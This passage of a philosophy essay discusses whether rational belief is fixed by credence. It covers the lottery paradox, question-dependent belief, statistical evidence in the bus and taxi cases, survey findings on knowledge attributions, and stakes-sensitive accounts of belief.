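Lin and Kelly's theorems weaken this as an objection to any particular rule, because anyone who wants closed beliefs that go beyond certainties has to accept some dependence on the question. But they don't show that every kind of dependence is equally acceptable. It seems reasonable for a person to have an opinion about ticket 1 when she thinks only about that ticket, and none when she considers all 100 tickets alike. It seems much less reasonable for the recipient to start suspecting Cara and Dan again because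 she has stopped telling them apart. The odds rule has this result, but the stability rule doesn't.

The objection is also stronger when people combine their answers. If 100 people each ask whether their own ticket will win, each may believe that it will lose, and together they would conclude that nobody will win. Olsson replies that a person has to take different questions in turn and update after each answer, instead of adding all the answers to her beliefs at once. In his example, someone with a threshold of 0.99 considers a lottery with a million tickets and rules out one ticket at a time. When only 99 are left, the next ticket has a 98/99 chance of losing, which is just below 0.99, so she stops.

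This prevents the contradiction, but it leaves her certain that one of the last 99 tickets will win, though her credence in that was originally about one in 10,000. If she had started from the other end, she would have been certain that the winner was among a different 99. Olsson is right that she can avoid inconsistency by taking one question at a time, but her beliefs then depend on the order in which she happens to ask them.

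The opposite view is that belief is always an answer to some question, so it makes no sense to ask what a person believes apart from one. Murillo Vargas (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, traces this view to Yalcin (2018) and Hoek (2022), and compares belief with conversation, where the same remark can be a good reply to one question and a useless reply to another. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, describe the usual model, in which a person's belief state is a set of pairs of questions and her answers to them. Her answer to a question commits her to any weaker answers to that question that it entails, but it need not commit her to anything about other questions. Closure therefore holds within each question but not across questions, which makes this a limited version of Kyburg's proposal. Neels (2024), in *Full belief, partial belief, and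 contrastive belief*, similarly avoids the lottery paradox by making belief depend on the alternatives a person is considering.

Ordinary speech gives this view some support. In Dorst's lottery, where Steve has 480 tickets and 520 other people have one each, people name Steve when asked who will win, but say he will lose when asked whether he will win or lose. Levi's rule gives both answers if q is above 0.96. With 521 possible winners, the limit is between 0.001 and 0.002, so only "Steve will win" survives. With two possible answers, the limit is above 0.48, Steve's chance of winning, so the rule rejects "Steve will win".

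Both answers can also be sensible guides to action. If you have to write down one name in a sweepstake, you should write "Steve". If someone offers you an even bet that he will win, you should decline. These choices raise different questions, and a defender of the view can say that a belief should guide only choices that raise the question it answers. But your credence of 0.48 is enough to explain both decisions, so the example doesn't show that beliefs add anything. If you hold both beliefs, you also need to know which question a choice raises before you can use either.

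Who sets the question may determine whether the dependence is objectionable. In *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), the context supplies it, partly because how probable a possibility is depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. The later paper, *Belief Revision from Probability*, says that it is usually the question under discussion in the conversation where someone is describing the believer. Two people discussing different questions could then both be right when one says that the recipient believes "Ann or Ben" and the other says that she has no opinion. This makes the framing effect a feature of how we talk about her, no more troubling than calling the same person tall in one conversation and short in another. But Lin and Kelly also want people to reason from their beliefs during the day without consulting their credences, and that requires the question to be the recipient's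 own.

Finally, even once the question is fixed, a person's credences may not determine her beliefs. In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín (2022) argues that what a person thinks depends on the question and is closed under entailment, and that she can rationally think something in which she has an arbitrarily low credence. Holguín also argues that thinking doesn't supervene on credence and is often literally a choice. On this view, there are strong reasons to say the same of belief, since thinking something seems to be just believing it. The view resembles Levi's, with the person left to choose how bold to be. The recipient might answer "Ann", "Ann or Ben" or "not Dan", though it would be strange to answer "Ben or Cara", which leaves out the most likely suspect.

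Clarke raises problems for the accounts of belief as guessing that Holguín, Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern have developed. If Holguín is right, at least about belief in the weak sense, two people with the same credences and the same question can give different answers without either making a mistake.

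## Equal confidence, different belief

Other philosophers think people with the same credences can differ in belief without choosing to be bolder or more cautious, because they have different kinds of evidence or because being wrong would be worse for some of them than for others.

Suppose a bus hits your car late at night and drives off. The bus belongs to either the Blue company or the Red company. In one version, you know that Blue runs 90% of the buses in the area, and you have no other relevant evidence. In the other, each company runs half the buses, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says it was a Blue bus. Your credence that it was a Blue bus should be 0.9 in both versions, since conditioning on the witness's report gives 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), which is 0.9. Yet many philosophers hold that only the witness entitles you to believe that it was a Blue bus.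 If you have only the market share, they think you should believe just that it probably was.

If the question is "Blue or Red?", each of the main rules gives the same result for both versions, because the credences are 0.9 and 0.1 each time. The threshold rule at 0.85, the odds rule with t at 3 and the stability rule at 0.7 all return "Blue", and the certainty rule returns no opinion.

### From the courtroom to belief

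The bus example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case. Mrs. Smith said that a bus had forced her off the road, and the company she sued had the only franchise for a bus line on that street. The court acknowledged that the mathematical chances perhaps favoured her, but ruled against her.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, replaced the bus with a taxi. A cab causes an accident at night, and six of the ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab. The probability that a Red Cab driver caused it is 0.6, and a civil claim only has to be more probable than not. Most people are still uncomfortable about making Red Cab pay. Thomson thinks they should be at least as uncomfortable about convicting a man of murder because he fired 95 of the 100 pellets shot at the victim, when only one pellet hit and nobody can tell whose it was.

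She suggests that people want a causal connection between the evidence and the alleged fact, which these cases lack. If a witness says that the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain why one of them caused an accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis neither explains why one of its cabs caused the accident nor is explained by that fact. Statistical evidence can have the right connection, though. If an organisation's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the organisation's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

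Thomson compares the cab case with a lottery. Alfred believes that Bert will lose because Bert holds only five of the hundred tickets. Bert does lose, but Alfred didn't know that he would, and he wouldn't have known even if more tickets had been sold. Alice believes that Bertha will lose because the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw. It is much more plausible that Alice knows. Alfred is missing something that would make it more than luck that he is right.

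Buchak (2014), in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, extends Thomson's argument about knowledge and legal liability to belief. In her version, Blue runs 80% of the buses and the witness in the comparison case is right only 75% of the time, so the case that supports belief is the one with the lower credence. She also imagines that you leave a seminar room and return to find your phone gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be 10/11 (about 0.91), but Jake could fairly protest that you have no evidence about him in particular. If men and women were equally likely to steal phones, and a 90% reliable witness said she saw Jake take it, you could believe that he did, even though your credence would be slightly lower.

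In one of Buchak's examples, a person loses a belief as her confidence rises. Kelly is on a game show and thinks that a contestant who hates her will choose the winner. Her credence that she won't win is 0.95, and she believes that she won't. She then learns that a fair 100-ticket lottery will decide the winner instead. Her credence rises to 0.99, but now she believes only that she almost certainly won't win. If Buchak is right about Kelly, no threshold for belief is correct, even one that varies with context, because neither the context nor the stakes have changed.

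### Why the numbers can't show the difference

Buchak argues that a defender of acceptance rules may not be able to find the kind of evidence in the person's other credences. Learning that Jake is a man and learning that he has a guilty look could make it equally probable that he stole the phone. If he did steal it, he wouldn't have looked guilty if he hadn't, but he would still have been a man. The guilty look is an effect of the theft, whereas his sex is only correlated with a higher rate of theft. In general, a probability distribution doesn't show whether two things are connected as cause and effect or only correlated, so one has to intervene in the world to find out.

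Buchak concludes that evidence determines rational credence and rational belief separately. The two usually agree because evidence that supports a high credence usually supports belief as well.

Staffel (2016) uses a version of the bus case against the stability rule, but treats the rule charitably. The market-share evidence is naturally treated like a lottery: if there are 100 buses, each has a probability of 0.01 of being the one that hit you. "One of the ninety Blue buses" isn't stable, because each of those buses is far less likely to have hit you than the ten Red ones together. With the witness, it is more natural to ask only which company's bus it was, and "Blue" is then stable. So Leitgeb can get the right result in both versions, provided the question changes with the evidence.

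The odds rule doesn't need that change. Suppose that in both versions you ask which of the 100 buses it was. With the market share alone, every bus is equally probable, so you reject none of them. With the witness, each of the fifty Blue buses has a credence of 0.018 and each of the fifty Red ones 0.002. The odds of any Blue bus against any Red one are 9 to 1, so with t at 3 you reject every Red bus and believe that it was a Blue one. Levi's rule with equal shares and q at 1 gives the same two results.

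This success doesn't extend to statistics that favour some individuals over others. In Jake's case, statistics alone give odds of 10 to 1, so both rules let you believe that he did it. In Staffel's example, one of six people jumped the fence at a soccer match. Your only evidence is how common fence-jumping was in each person's section, which gives credences of 0.50, 0.30, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The odds rule with t at 3, Levi's rule with q at 1 and the stability rule at 0.5 all let you believe that one of the first two did it, and so that the other four are innocent.

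Staffel argues that we can reinterpret the propositions in any credence distribution so that they concern lottery tickets or rest only on statistics. A rule that depends only on the pattern of numbers must then treat the reinterpreted case like the original.

Leitgeb could let the person's stakes, interests and attention raise the threshold to 1 in such cases. Staffel replies that these factors would then forbid the belief whether or not it was stable, so stability would explain little. Stability also cannot serve as a first filter, with the other factors choosing among the beliefs that pass. Suppose someone gives "p and q" a credence of 0.44, "p but not q" 0.32, "q but not p" 0.18 and "neither" 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule lets her believe p. If she also wonders how a coin landed, each possibility splits into two equal halves. Her strongest stable proposition now includes possibilities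 in which p is false, so she loses the belief, although the coin has nothing to do with p.

### Belief and what is normal

Smith (2010), in *What Else Justification Could Be*, proposes that whether a belief is justified depends on what would need explaining if it were false, rather than on how probable it is. In his example, his computer picks a background colour at random each time he turns it on, with a 999,999 in a million chance of blue and a one in a million chance of red. He turns it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random process, walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce might be hallucinating or the lighting might be odd, so his evidence makes it less than 99.9999% probable that the screen is blue. On Smith's view, Bruce may still believe that it is blue, while Smith himself should say only that it almost certainly is.

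If Bruce is wrong, something must have gone wrong with his eyes or the lighting. If the screen turned out red, that would need no special explanation, because the red value was as likely to come up as any particular blue one. Smith says that evidence normally supports a proposition when the most normal worlds in which the evidence is true and the proposition false are less normal than the most normal worlds in which both are true. Here "normal" doesn't mean "frequent". *Justification knowledge and normality* (Littlejohn 2020) summarizes the view as saying that abnormal events call for explanation and normal ones don't.

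This gives the verdict Buchak wants in the bus case. If the witness is wrong, there must be some reason why, but no further explanation is needed if the bus was one of Red's 10%. The definition also secures closure, because if X and Y are each true in all the most normal worlds that fit your evidence, "X and Y" is too. In a fair lottery, a win for one ticket is as normal as a win for any other, so you can't believe that any particular ticket will lose.

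This ranks possibilities much as plausibility orders do, but probability doesn't determine the ranking, so small risks can still add up. If the author in the preface paradox has evidence that normically supports each of her fifty claims, it also normically supports their conjunction, so she may believe that her whole book is correct while thinking that it very probably isn't.

Blome-Tillmann's *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* offers a counterexample to Smith's approach and argues that normic support doesn't explain why courts are reluctant to rely on bare statistics. Lewis Ross lists several rival explanations besides those of Thomson, Buchak and Smith. According to some, statistical evidence is not sensitive to the truth, and according to others, a belief based on it could too easily have been false.

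### What people say about such cases

These arguments depend heavily on intuitions, some of which psychologists and philosophers have tested. In *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, Friedman and Turri (2015) gave short stories to American participants recruited online and asked whether a character who believes something true "knows" it or "only believes" it. In the first experiment, Abigail says that a stranger's lottery ticket is a loser, or that a striped animal is a zebra and not a painted mule. The table shows the share who chose "knows".

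| Story | Participants | Belief from odds or general figures | Belief from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, or a zebra | 138 | 11% (ticket) | 78% (zebra at a zoo), 73% (zebra on a farm) |
| Is the dancing bear a real bear? | 67 | 42% (considers the odds) | 74% (looks carefully) |
| A ticket in a rigged lottery | 155 | 14% (the odds) | 35% (the mafia rigged it) |
| Is the soil "terragenic"? | 113 | 27% (figures for the region) | 48% (test of this soil) |
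| Does the plant contain a chemical? | 365 in all, with the next two | 49% (book on such plants) | 68% (test of this plant) |
| Does the beret contain a fibre? | | 42% (research on such berets) | 61% (test of this beret) |
| Is the bowl Minoan? | | 52% (similar bowls) | 46% (this bowl) |

The last three stories are the closest to the bus example, because the evidence makes the conclusion 99% likely in both versions. In two of them, participants were more willing to grant knowledge when the figure concerned the particular item, but the bowl story showed no such difference. Friedman and Turri explain the difference by distinguishing an "outside view", which draws on the population an item belongs to, from an "inside view", which draws on the item itself. Turri's *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases* reports a further experiment that supports this explanation. An earlier paper by Turri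 and Friedman (2013) instead suggested that some people deny knowledge in lottery cases out of formulaic habits of speech, like the New York lottery's motto, "Hey, you never know".

Most participants also thought that beliefs based on the odds were justified. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018) examined this in *Lottery judgments* with two surveys, recruiting 500 people and keeping 437 responses. The first survey described Harry, who believes that his lottery ticket has lost. When he based this on a one-in-14-million chance of winning, 83% of participants called his belief justified, compared with 96% when he had heard the numbers on the evening news. When he believed only that the ticket had very likely lost, the share was 94% for either kind of evidence. In the second survey, which used odds and a rigged lottery, 90% of answers counted Harry's belief as justified and 19% counted it as knowledge.

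When the chance of winning fell from one in 10,000 to one in 10⁸⁰, the share who called the belief justified rose from 82% to 97%, but the share who called it knowledge hardly changed, from 14% to 17%. This suggests that ordinary judgements of justified belief respond to probability in a way that judgements of knowledge do not.

The surveys therefore support Thomson's claim about knowledge much better than Buchak's claim about belief, but they are weak evidence about the bus case. Ebert and colleagues didn't fix the probability that the news was right, so their 13-point gap between odds and testimony may partly reflect a difference in confidence. Many participants may also have taken "justified" to mean only "not to blame", a possibility that Friedman and Turri raise. Courtroom experiments by other researchers have used probabilities closer to the one in the bus case. According to Ebert and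 colleagues, mock jurors were unwilling to find a defendant liable when bare statistics made liability 80% likely, but a majority were willing at 99.9%.

### When being wrong costs more

In the other pair of cases, only the stakes differ. Suppose you have the witness's testimony and a credence of 0.9 that the bus was Blue's. You can claim against Blue or do nothing. If the bus was Blue's, a claim gains you $100. If it wasn't, the claim costs you a $5 fee in one case and $2,000 in legal costs in the other.

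Brian Weatherson (2005) holds, roughly, that you believe a proposition when supposing it true would not change any of your preferences among the options you actually face. Buchak counts this as a threshold view whose threshold depends on the stakes. The table applies Weatherson's account to the claim.

| Your options | Expected values at credence 0.9 | Best option now | Best option if it was certainly Blue's | Do you believe "Blue"? |
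|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, with $5 at risk, or do nothing | $89.50 and $0 | claim | claim | yes |
| Claim, with $2,000 at risk, or do nothing | −$110 and $0 | do nothing | claim | no |
| Claim, with $5 at risk, do nothing, or first make a 20-cent call that settles it | $89.50, $0 and $89.80 | call | claim | no |

If a mistaken claim costs C dollars, and you can only claim or do nothing, claiming is better when your credence is above C/(100 + C). That is about 0.95 when C is 2,000, but only about 0.05 when C is 5. You could then believe "Blue" at a credence of 0.06 under this test alone, so the account also needs a minimum, such as a credence above one half.

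Weatherson's full definition is stricter, and it gives him closure for propositions that matter to the decision. You believe X only if supposing X leaves your preferences the same, both on its own and when you add it to any other supposition at issue. If you believe both X and Y, then supposing X doesn't change your preferences, and neither does adding Y to that supposition. So supposing "X and Y" doesn't change them, and you believe "X and Y".

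The last row of the table shows how much the options matter. Your credence and how bad a mistake would be are the same as in the first row, but you lose the belief because someone offers you an easy way to check. Some will find this absurd, but *Rationality*, a book chapter with a similar approach, accepts it. The chapter holds that rational people drop beliefs when being wrong would be too harmful or when reopening the question would be easy enough. It adds that they can't do this by consciously asking whether to drop a belief, because asking already calls the belief into doubt.

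Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that stakes affect whether a belief is justified, because if you are justified in believing something, you are also justified in acting as if it were true. You aren't justified in claiming when $2,000 is at risk, so you aren't justified in believing that the bus was Blue's, even though your evidence is the same as in the $5 case. Weatherson instead makes the stakes part of what it is to believe something. On either view, two people with the same credence can rationally differ in belief.

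Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder (2014) object to making belief a matter of credence and current stakes. They argue that a rational person's beliefs shouldn't come and go because of changes in her options or preferences that have no bearing on whether those beliefs are true. Like Levi, they add that someone who believes a falsehood is mistaken, while someone who merely has a high credence in it need not be.

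Ross and Schroeder hold that to believe something is to be disposed, by default, to treat it as true in reasoning. You can override this disposition on a particular occasion and still have it, just as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile. So if you face legal costs of $2,000, you can stop relying on your belief that the bus was Blue's without losing the belief. On their account, such beliefs rule out possibilities before a decision, and credences are then used to weigh the possibilities that remain, as in Staffel's tennis example.

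This makes belief depend much less closely on credence. Habits of reasoning take time to form, and two people with a credence of 0.9 may have formed different ones. It also lets a defender of acceptance rules say that the rule gives the default, and that the stakes only determine when to use it. But the default must depend on the stakes a person usually faces, since treating "Blue" as true is a reasonable habit only if mistakes usually do little harm.

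### Knowledge or blame instead of belief

One reply to both pairs of cases is that they are not about belief. The surveys support this for the bus, since most people call a belief about a losing ticket justified but deny that it is knowledge. Thomson makes a similar suggestion about stakes. If someone asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, you can say "I know there is" because you put some there this morning. If a mistake would be terrible for the person asking, you should look first. On Thomson's view, the possible loss affects only what you may properly say, and you might have known all along.

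Buchak argues that belief itself matters because blame depends on it. If your credence is 0.99 that someone stole a candy bar, you feel a little indignation. If your credence is 0.2 that someone stole from a hungry orphan, you feel none, though the expected wrong may be greater. For example, if the first theft counts as a wrong of 1 and the second as 10, the expected wrongs are 0.99 and 2. Buchak also says that even if 99.9% of the people in some group steal, it would be wrong to blame one of them on that basis alone.

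A defender of credence could say that blaming someone on statistics alone is especially unfair, and that this unfairness counts against doing it. Buchak answers that a high enough credence would outweigh the unfairness, whereas we treat such blame as forbidden. Mock jurors did find liability at 99.9%, which suggests that people are less strict than this in civil cases, though paying damages isn't the same as being blamed.

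The weak point in Buchak's argument is her norm that we should blame someone if and only if we "believe (or know)" that the person did wrong. If blame requires knowledge, you can believe that Jake took your phone and still have no right to blame him. It may sound harsh to say that you believe he took it, but that may be because saying so amounts to accusing him. The bus case is easier to think about. If someone asked you which company's bus you think it was, you could naturally answer "Blue's, I suppose", based on market share alone.

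That answer expresses the weak attitude that Hawthorne and his colleagues describe, so the reply works better if belief is weak than if it is the strong attitude a person relies on when she plans. The market share doesn't seem to settle the question for you as the witness does, and Smith's computer example supports the same point without involving blame. Wolfgang Schwarz would question whether there is a separate strong state at all. He notes that every desire has a strength, and nobody supposes that there are ungraded desires as well. Perhaps there are no ungraded beliefs either, and only the word "belief" is ungraded. The cases would then show when we use the word, which could depend on evidence and stakes without any difference in the person's state of mind.

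### A finer look at the credences

Another reply is that the credences are not really equal. In the stakes cases, the idea is that a person's credences change with the context. In the bus case, the usual suggestion is that credences based on statistics are less resilient.

Suppose that in each version a second, independent witness, also 90% reliable, says that the bus was Red's. Your credence in "Blue" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in both. The results match because, when the chance of getting some new evidence depends only on whose bus it was, your new credence depends only on that chance and your old credence. In Buchak's version, with a contrary witness who is 75% reliable, the statistical credence falls from 0.8 to 0.57 and the other from 0.75 to 0.5, so the credence that seems not to support belief stays higher.

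Other news affects the two versions differently. If you learn that the first witness is colour-blind and was guessing, your credence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the witness version, but not in the market-share version, where you never relied on her. If you learn that Blue's buses were off the road that night, the market share no longer supports your credence, though this news would also be strong evidence against the witness. So your whole credence distribution differs between the versions, but your credence is no more resilient in the witness version, because each credence is fragile to news about its own source.

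One could also deny that statistics should produce high credence about individuals. Buchak objects that, if only money is at stake, you should still prefer betting on Blue at 0.8 to betting on the other company at 0.75. Anyone who lowers the credence in Blue to explain the lack of belief has to explain that preference some other way.

This reply can save at most supervenience. Buchak and Staffel show that no rule can succeed if it depends only on the pattern of the numbers, but a function of credences may also depend on which propositions have which numbers. If you are certain of your evidence, then in one version you have credence 1 that a witness spoke, and in the other you don't. Two people with the same credence in every proposition would then have the same evidence, and if evidence settles what they should believe, they should believe the same things. One could also include credences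 about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the witness would have said "Blue" if the bus had been Red's. Buchak doubts that a rational person must have opinions about this, and adds that credences would then have to be much more complex than philosophers ordinarily suppose.

A function like this exists, but it is a poor acceptance rule. Unlike a threshold or an odds ratio, it has no formula that applies to new cases. The credence of 0.9 in "Blue" also does very little to determine whether "Blue" is believed, because whether 0.9 is enough depends on the evidence.

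### More inputs

The remaining reply is to accept that stakes and the kind of evidence matter, and treat them as parameters alongside the threshold and the question. We can then test whether belief still depends on credence by holding the new parameters fixed and varying the credence.

Stakes pass this test. Suppose the options and their values are fixed, and "Blue" passes Weatherson's test at 0.9. It then passes at every higher credence, because the difference in expected value between any two options changes linearly with your credence. If one option is better than another at both 0.9 and 1, it is better everywhere in between. Lowering your credence far enough eventually makes you lose the belief. The parameter is also independent of your beliefs, since it depends on what you can do and what you stand to gain or lose. The claim that credence determines belief for a given decision is therefore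 still informative, although credence no longer determines a person's beliefs across all her decisions.

The kind of evidence is harder for an acceptance rule to accommodate. Suppose belief needs both a credence of at least 0.85 and the right kind of evidence, so that credence is only one necessary condition. With a witness, you believe at 0.9 but not at 0.7. With the market share alone, credence makes no difference below certainty, if Buchak is right that even 99.9% is not enough. And when the evidence changes from one kind to the other, as it does for Kelly, you can lose a belief even as your confidence rises.

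The parameter is also hard to define independently. The label "statistical" doesn't work, since Thomson's hiring figures are statistical and do support a conclusion about an individual. A causal definition fits the bus case, but it requires facts about causes that the credences may not include. To explain which evidence should move credence more than belief, Jackson appeals instead to the possibilities that the evidence makes salient. A figure like "90% of the buses are Blue's" immediately brings the other 10% to mind, whereas a witness's statement doesn't usually make us think that she could be mistaken. But describing the witness as "wrong one time in ten" may make us think of this, and belief would then depend on how someone phrased the evidence. Buchak objects that whether a person deserves blame on given evidence doesn't depend on phrasing.

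On Smith's account, what a person may believe depends only on which possibilities are normal given her evidence. Changing her credences without changing the evidence makes no difference. One could still list credence as an input to the rule, but the rule would return the same beliefs without it.

The same is true of any rule that takes a person's total evidence as a parameter. Her starting credences and total evidence determine her present credences by conditioning, so a rule that takes both as inputs doesn't need her present credence of 0.9 as a separate input.
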